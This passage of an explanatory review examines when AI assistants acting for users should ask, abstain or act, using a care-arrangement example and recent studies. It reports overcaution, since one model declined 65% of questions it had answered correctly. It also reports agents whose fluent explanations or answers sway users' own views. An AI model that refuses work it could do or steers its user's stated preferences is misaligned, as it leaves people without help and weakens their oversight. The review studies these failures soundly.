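Participants also compared two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one produced by the model, without knowing which was which. Five of the 20 preferred the model's chart. They may have been right, since one of them had misread some of the questionnaire and another thought she had chosen too many middle answers.

However, the explanations could be too persuasive. One man had given his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it to Day. When he read this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have dismissed a value he holds because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues consider it a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. They stress that they measured how accurate the model seemed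 to people, which may differ from how accurate it was.

People may trust a model even more if they helped to make it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, July 2026), 12 people in the UK helped develop agents that would represent them in decisions about home energy. Each participant corrected a description of themselves, then compared their answers to three test questions with their agent's. If the agent was badly wrong, software revised the description and the agent tried again. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

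The participants and their agents also separately answered questions about five new situations. Some agents matched their person on nearly everything and others on almost nothing. People sometimes chose a neutral answer, but the agents never did. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when there is little renewable power. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person was against. Agents did best on questions where participants mostly agreed with one another, which is where knowing the individual matters least.

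None of the participants could have noticed these patterns, because each saw only their own agent. They had also watched it improve until it passed the tests they saw. Fell suggests that two biases added to their trust. People tend to see general statements as personal when presented that way, as with horoscopes (the Barnum effect), and to overvalue things they helped build (the IKEA effect).

Some participants also shifted their views towards their agents' answers. One opposed automatic control of appliances until he read his agent's answer, then decided that he objected only to control by someone else. He may have gained a real insight, but the change also made the agent look more accurate than it had been. Twelve people are too few to show how common any of this is. Fell also points out that people's views on unfamiliar subjects shift, so their later answers are not fixed either.

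### Correcting what an assistant has already said

An assistant could let its user correct it continually instead of asking for approval once. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. On Habermolt, AI agents debate questions on behalf of their users and rank statements that the group might agree on. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and writes opinions in the user's name. It can join debates without asking only if it judges its notes on the user sufficient. Users can edit the notes, opinions and rankings at any time. Once a week, the site emails them the one action by their agent that a language model has picked as most likely to misrepresent them.

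Only 8 of the 91 users who submitted an opinion through the site's own agents revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but the opinions were often not very personal. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Opinions varied more when the agent had interviewed its user about the topic, although only 33 opinions in the comparison came from interviews. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

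The weekly email would also probably miss mistakes in the agent's notes, because the language model looks for conflicts between the agent's actions and those notes. If the notes wrongly stated that Amina would accept any care home with a good inspection report, an opinion that repeated this would look faithful to her views.

When a user corrects the notes, the agent's future opinions change but its past ones don't. This problem could be worse for a personal assistant. Suppose Amina's assistant has told four agencies that her father doesn't mind who washes him. If she corrected the note, all four would still be misinformed, and the assistant could update them only if it had kept a record of whom it told. Low and colleagues add that the site can't distinguish a corrected error from a change of mind, and they suggest asking the user. The agencies need to know in either case, but only an error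 is a reason to trust the assistant less.

### A test with sealed predictions

Amina could get better evidence by making the assistant commit itself before she answers. A practical test might go like this:

1. The assistant predicts her answers to 40 questions, with a reason and a level of confidence for each, and seals the file so that nobody can change it.
2. Amina answers without seeing the predictions. She can also say that she doesn't know, and the assistant can predict that she will.
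3. Many of the questions describe situations she has never discussed, or change one fact in a familiar situation, such as whether her sister lives nearby.
4. The assistant's score is compared with what the most common answer among other people would have scored, a baseline that beat language models in Ahn and colleagues' study.
5. Three weeks later, Amina answers the same questions again.
6. She looks at the assistant's reasons next to reasons written for other people who gave the same answers, and tries to pick out her own.

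Suppose these are the results:

| Source | Matches with Amina's first answers, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among other people | 22 |
| Assistant | 27 |
| Amina three weeks later | 32 |

The assistant was right 68% of the time, but someone who knew nothing about Amina would have been right 55% of the time. If her own consistency is the ceiling, the assistant made half of the possible improvement over that 55%. Its score on the 18 questions where she disagrees with most people is more revealing. If it got 20 of the other 22 right, it got only 7 of these 18. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* makes a similar check by looking separately at people with unusually high or low personality scores.

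Forty questions give only a rough estimate, since luck could easily raise or lower the assistant's score by three. Amina could answer a few questions a week to build a longer record. She should also explain any answers that changed between the two sessions, in case a deadline caused the change.

The last step guards against the Barnum effect. "You want what is best for your father" will seem right to Amina, as it would to almost anybody. If she can't tell her own reasons from a stranger's, the assistant hasn't shown that it understands hers.

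Reasons can also show how serious a disagreement is. One of Fell's participants opposed an energy scheme because a sick child might be unable to get warm. The agent's answer supported the scheme but called for "strong transparency and safeguards". Both raised safety concerns, but the agent does not seem to have treated them as a possible reason to reject the scheme.

A good result would apply only to the subjects tested, and only to what Amina says she would do. It could be enough reason to let the assistant book her father's taxis, but not to let it choose his carer.

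### When is a question worth the interruption?

However well an assistant does on the test, it will sometimes be unsure what its user wants. A simple rule is that it should act alone only if:

chance of error × loss from the error < cost of interrupting

Suppose Amina's assistant is about to book a carer for a month of mornings. There is a 10% chance she wanted afternoons, and changing the booking later would cost £300. Booking without asking would therefore cost her £30 on average. If an interruption is as bad for her as losing £5, the assistant should ask first. It should book without asking only if the chance of error is below about 1.7% (£5 divided by £300).

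Suppose the assistant wrongly puts the chance of error at 1%. It calculates an expected loss of £3, so it doesn't ask. This saves Amina a £5 interruption but exposes her to an expected loss of £30. The rule protects users least when the assistant is overconfident, because overconfidence also stops it from asking.

A model's stated confidence can differ from how often it is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an average gap of 16 to 27 percentage points between the two in question-answering tests. For scores that the researchers had calibrated, the gap was only 3 to 11 points.

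Sealed predictions could reveal this sort of overconfidence. If an assistant estimates a 1% chance of error for each of 40 predictions, and the true chance is 10%, it has only about a 1.5% chance of getting all 40 right. Amina or the developer could then raise the assistant's error estimates before it used them in the rule.

The simple rule assumes that asking would prevent the error. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version. For each possible question, the assistant imagines the answers it might get and works out what it would do after each. The value of the question is:

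expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of acting now

The assistant asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts if no question is worth that burden. A question that couldn't change what the assistant does has no value, however much the answer would reveal. Asking Amina about her favourite music might teach the assistant a lot about her, but wouldn't help it choose between mornings and afternoons. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, in tests that included medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping.

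People also give wrong answers, perhaps because they are tired or misread the question. A theorem in *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on telling real changes in a user's preferences from planted memories, takes this into account. Asking pays only if:

chance of error without asking > cost of asking ÷ loss + chance that the answer is wrong

In the booking example, the cost divided by the loss is 1.7%. If Amina's answers are wrong 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 6.7%, and the assistant should still ask. At 9%, it is 10.7%, and asking isn't worth it. The theorem assumes this error rate is constant, but Amina is probably more likely to answer wrongly late at night than after breakfast.

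An assistant can undervalue a question if it considers each decision separately. Suppose it books 20 visits, each with a 1% chance of a £300 mistake. The expected loss on each visit is £3, less than the £5 cost of asking, so it never asks. But if all 20 bookings depend on the same guess about whether her father would accept a male carer, a wrong guess affects every visit. The total expected loss is £60, which one £5 question could prevent.

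### What an interruption costs

Treating the cost of asking as a fixed £5 is a simplification. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separately counts the interruption, the person's time in answering and the delay to the task. It also lets the assistant search its records before or after it asks. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in Amina's messages, and that each search would find it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the answer is less likely to be there, so a second search has a 21% chance, and a third, if that fails too, has a 14% chance. As the chance falls, asking her eventually becomes better than searching again.

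An assistant with other work to do may do better to ask early, because Amina can reply while it gets on with the rest. If several agents work for her, their questions compete for her attention. Wang and colleagues show that the best question to answer first depends on everything else waiting, so the agents can't find the best order by each rating its own question. In simulations with three or four tasks, their coordination method reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules.

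*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that interruptions do more harm at some points in a task than at others. Assistants can adjust to this to some extent. In *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, Claude Sonnet 4.5 benefited more from each question when its instructions implied that the user's time was more valuable.

### Where the rule breaks down

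Some losses have no sensible price. If a carer humiliates Amina's father, a refund won't make up for it. But she may not need an exact price, because the rule requires only a comparison. If the chance of error is 10% and an interruption is as bad as losing £5, the assistant should ask about any mistake worse than losing £50. If the chance is 1%, the threshold rises to £500. Amina can be sure that the humiliation would be worse than losing £500 without saying how much worse.

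This doesn't help if she refuses to trade her father's dignity for money at all. The assistant would then have to ask nearly every time, because there is nearly always some chance of harming his dignity. She would need to say which risks she wants to hear about, and the assistant would need to recognise them, perhaps from a record of what she looks for in a good carer, as in thick models of value.

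The chance of error can also be hard to define. If two arrangements are incomparable, neither choice is an error, so the rule would let the assistant pick one without asking. Chang's Parity Framework avoids this by passing such choices to the person.

The rule also doesn't cover choices that Amina wants to make herself. Suppose the assistant could predict almost exactly how she would tell her father that a stranger will help him wash. The chance of error would be tiny, but she would be appalled if the assistant sent him the message. A designer could count leaving her out as another loss, but someone would still have to decide which choices that loss applies to, and only Amina can really do that.

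### Deciding in advance what to delegate

Amina has to decide in advance which kinds of decisions to hand over, because if she considered each one separately, she might as well make them all herself. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice using three features of an agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the user's, and which options it can find and act on (its reach).

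One of their examples involves a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take the payoff, or leave it and get nothing. On average it is worth 2, so she opens it. Bob has better information, because he learns one of the two amounts that the box doesn't contain. But his values differ from hers. Half the time he treats every payoff as 4 higher than it is for her, and half the time as 3 lower. Alice's average payoffs are:

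| Who decides | Average payoff for Alice |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he shared her values | 2.33 |
| Bob, with his own values | 1.92 |

Bob's information makes him worth using only if his values are close enough to Alice's. Herrmann and colleagues score the decisions slightly differently, but they also conclude that Alice should decide for herself.

In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but has access to more boxes. Alice has access to three, and facing one of them at random is worth about 0.67 to her on average. Bob has access to the same three and two better ones, which raises the average to 1.9. Even if he charged her 1 each time, she would be better off letting him choose.

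Similarly, Amina's assistant might contact 40 care agencies in an afternoon, while she could ring three. It might therefore find her a better carer even if it understood her less well than she understands herself. But an assistant that can act for her can also do more harm, because it could sign a bad contract instead of only giving her a list of agencies.

Handing over every decision requires much more. Even if the assistant shares Amina's values, she should do this only when she trusts its expectations completely. For example, if she learned only that it expected an arrangement to save at least £50 a week, she would have to expect the same. If its values may differ from hers, she must also be confident that she would agree with its preferences once she knew exactly what it believed and wanted.

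Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating some kinds of decision can make sense even when delegating all of them doesn't. That seems right, and sealed predictions could help Amina choose which kinds to delegate if they're scored separately for travel, money and her father's care. But their framework assumes both she and the assistant maximise expected utility, so it can't score a choice between incomparable options.

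### Alternatives to asking

An assistant that shouldn't simply go ahead has other options besides asking a question.

| Response | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Amina knows the answer, and it could change what the assistant does | Too many questions wear her out |
| Abstain | A mistake would be serious and waiting costs little | A deadline may pass |
| Offer options with reasons | She hasn't made up her mind | The reasons may sway her too much |
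| Act reversibly | She would notice a mistake and could undo it cheaply | She may not look in time |
| Follow agreed role norms | Similar decisions come up often, or the assistant misjudges its own accuracy | A fixed rule suits some cases badly |

An assistant has to know when to abstain. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models could decline factual questions they had answered earlier. On one set, GPT-4o declined 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also 65% of those it had got right. Gemma 4, a smaller model from Google, declined only 17% and 14% respectively. An assistant like GPT-4o would leave Amina with most of the work, and one like Gemma 4 would rarely abstain when it should. Doing nothing can also decide the matter, for instance if a care home will hold a place only until Friday.

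Offering Amina options works better than asking her directly when she hasn't decided what she wants. But the reasons given with the options could persuade her, as Day's explanations persuaded some participants. Yun and colleagues recommend adding some friction. The assistant could ask what she thinks first, give reasons for and against each option, and show her the messages it based its claims about her on.

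A confidence score may not help much. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may place too much trust in a precise number, even one that is accurate on average. A score such as "87% likely to suit you" could make Amina stop thinking about a choice she would otherwise have considered carefully.

If a mistake is easy to undo, it can be better to act first and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. When corrections took little effort, it often calculated that asking would add nothing. In simulated cooking tasks where it couldn't rely on corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44%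 for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when the researchers let them reason for longer.

All of these users were simulated, though, and those who could correct the assistant generally did so when it was wrong. Habermolt's figures suggest that real people may not. Suppose Amina can cancel a mistaken booking for £20 within two days, but after that the mistake costs £300. If the assistant has a 10% chance of error and she always checks in time, acting first costs £2 on average, which is less than the £5 cost of asking her. If she checks in time only half the time, acting first costs £16 on average, and the assistant should ask. Some actions are also harder to undo than they look. For example, Amina can cancel a carer, but her father may already have met and liked them.

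Role norms are standing rules about what an assistant may do in its job, like those for a secretary who can move the boss's meetings but can't resign on the boss's behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences* that AI systems should follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people affected have agreed on. Amina and her assistant might agree that it can book taxis and spend up to £50, must show her any message to her father before sending it, and can't sign a care contract without her.

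These rules don't depend on the assistant's estimate of its own accuracy, so they would still protect her if it wrongly put the chance of error at 1%. They would also protect people with unusual values. Similarly, Fell's participants all preferred at first an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, although some expected to allow it more independence as they came to trust it.

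Fixed rules can also block actions the user would want. A £50 limit could stop the assistant from paying for a £60 taxi to the hospital while Amina is on a plane. She could add an exception for emergencies, but the assistant would then have to judge what counts as one. Her father and sister may also want a say in the rules, because Amina can let the assistant share her own diary but should ask them before it shares her father's medical history or her sister's free days.
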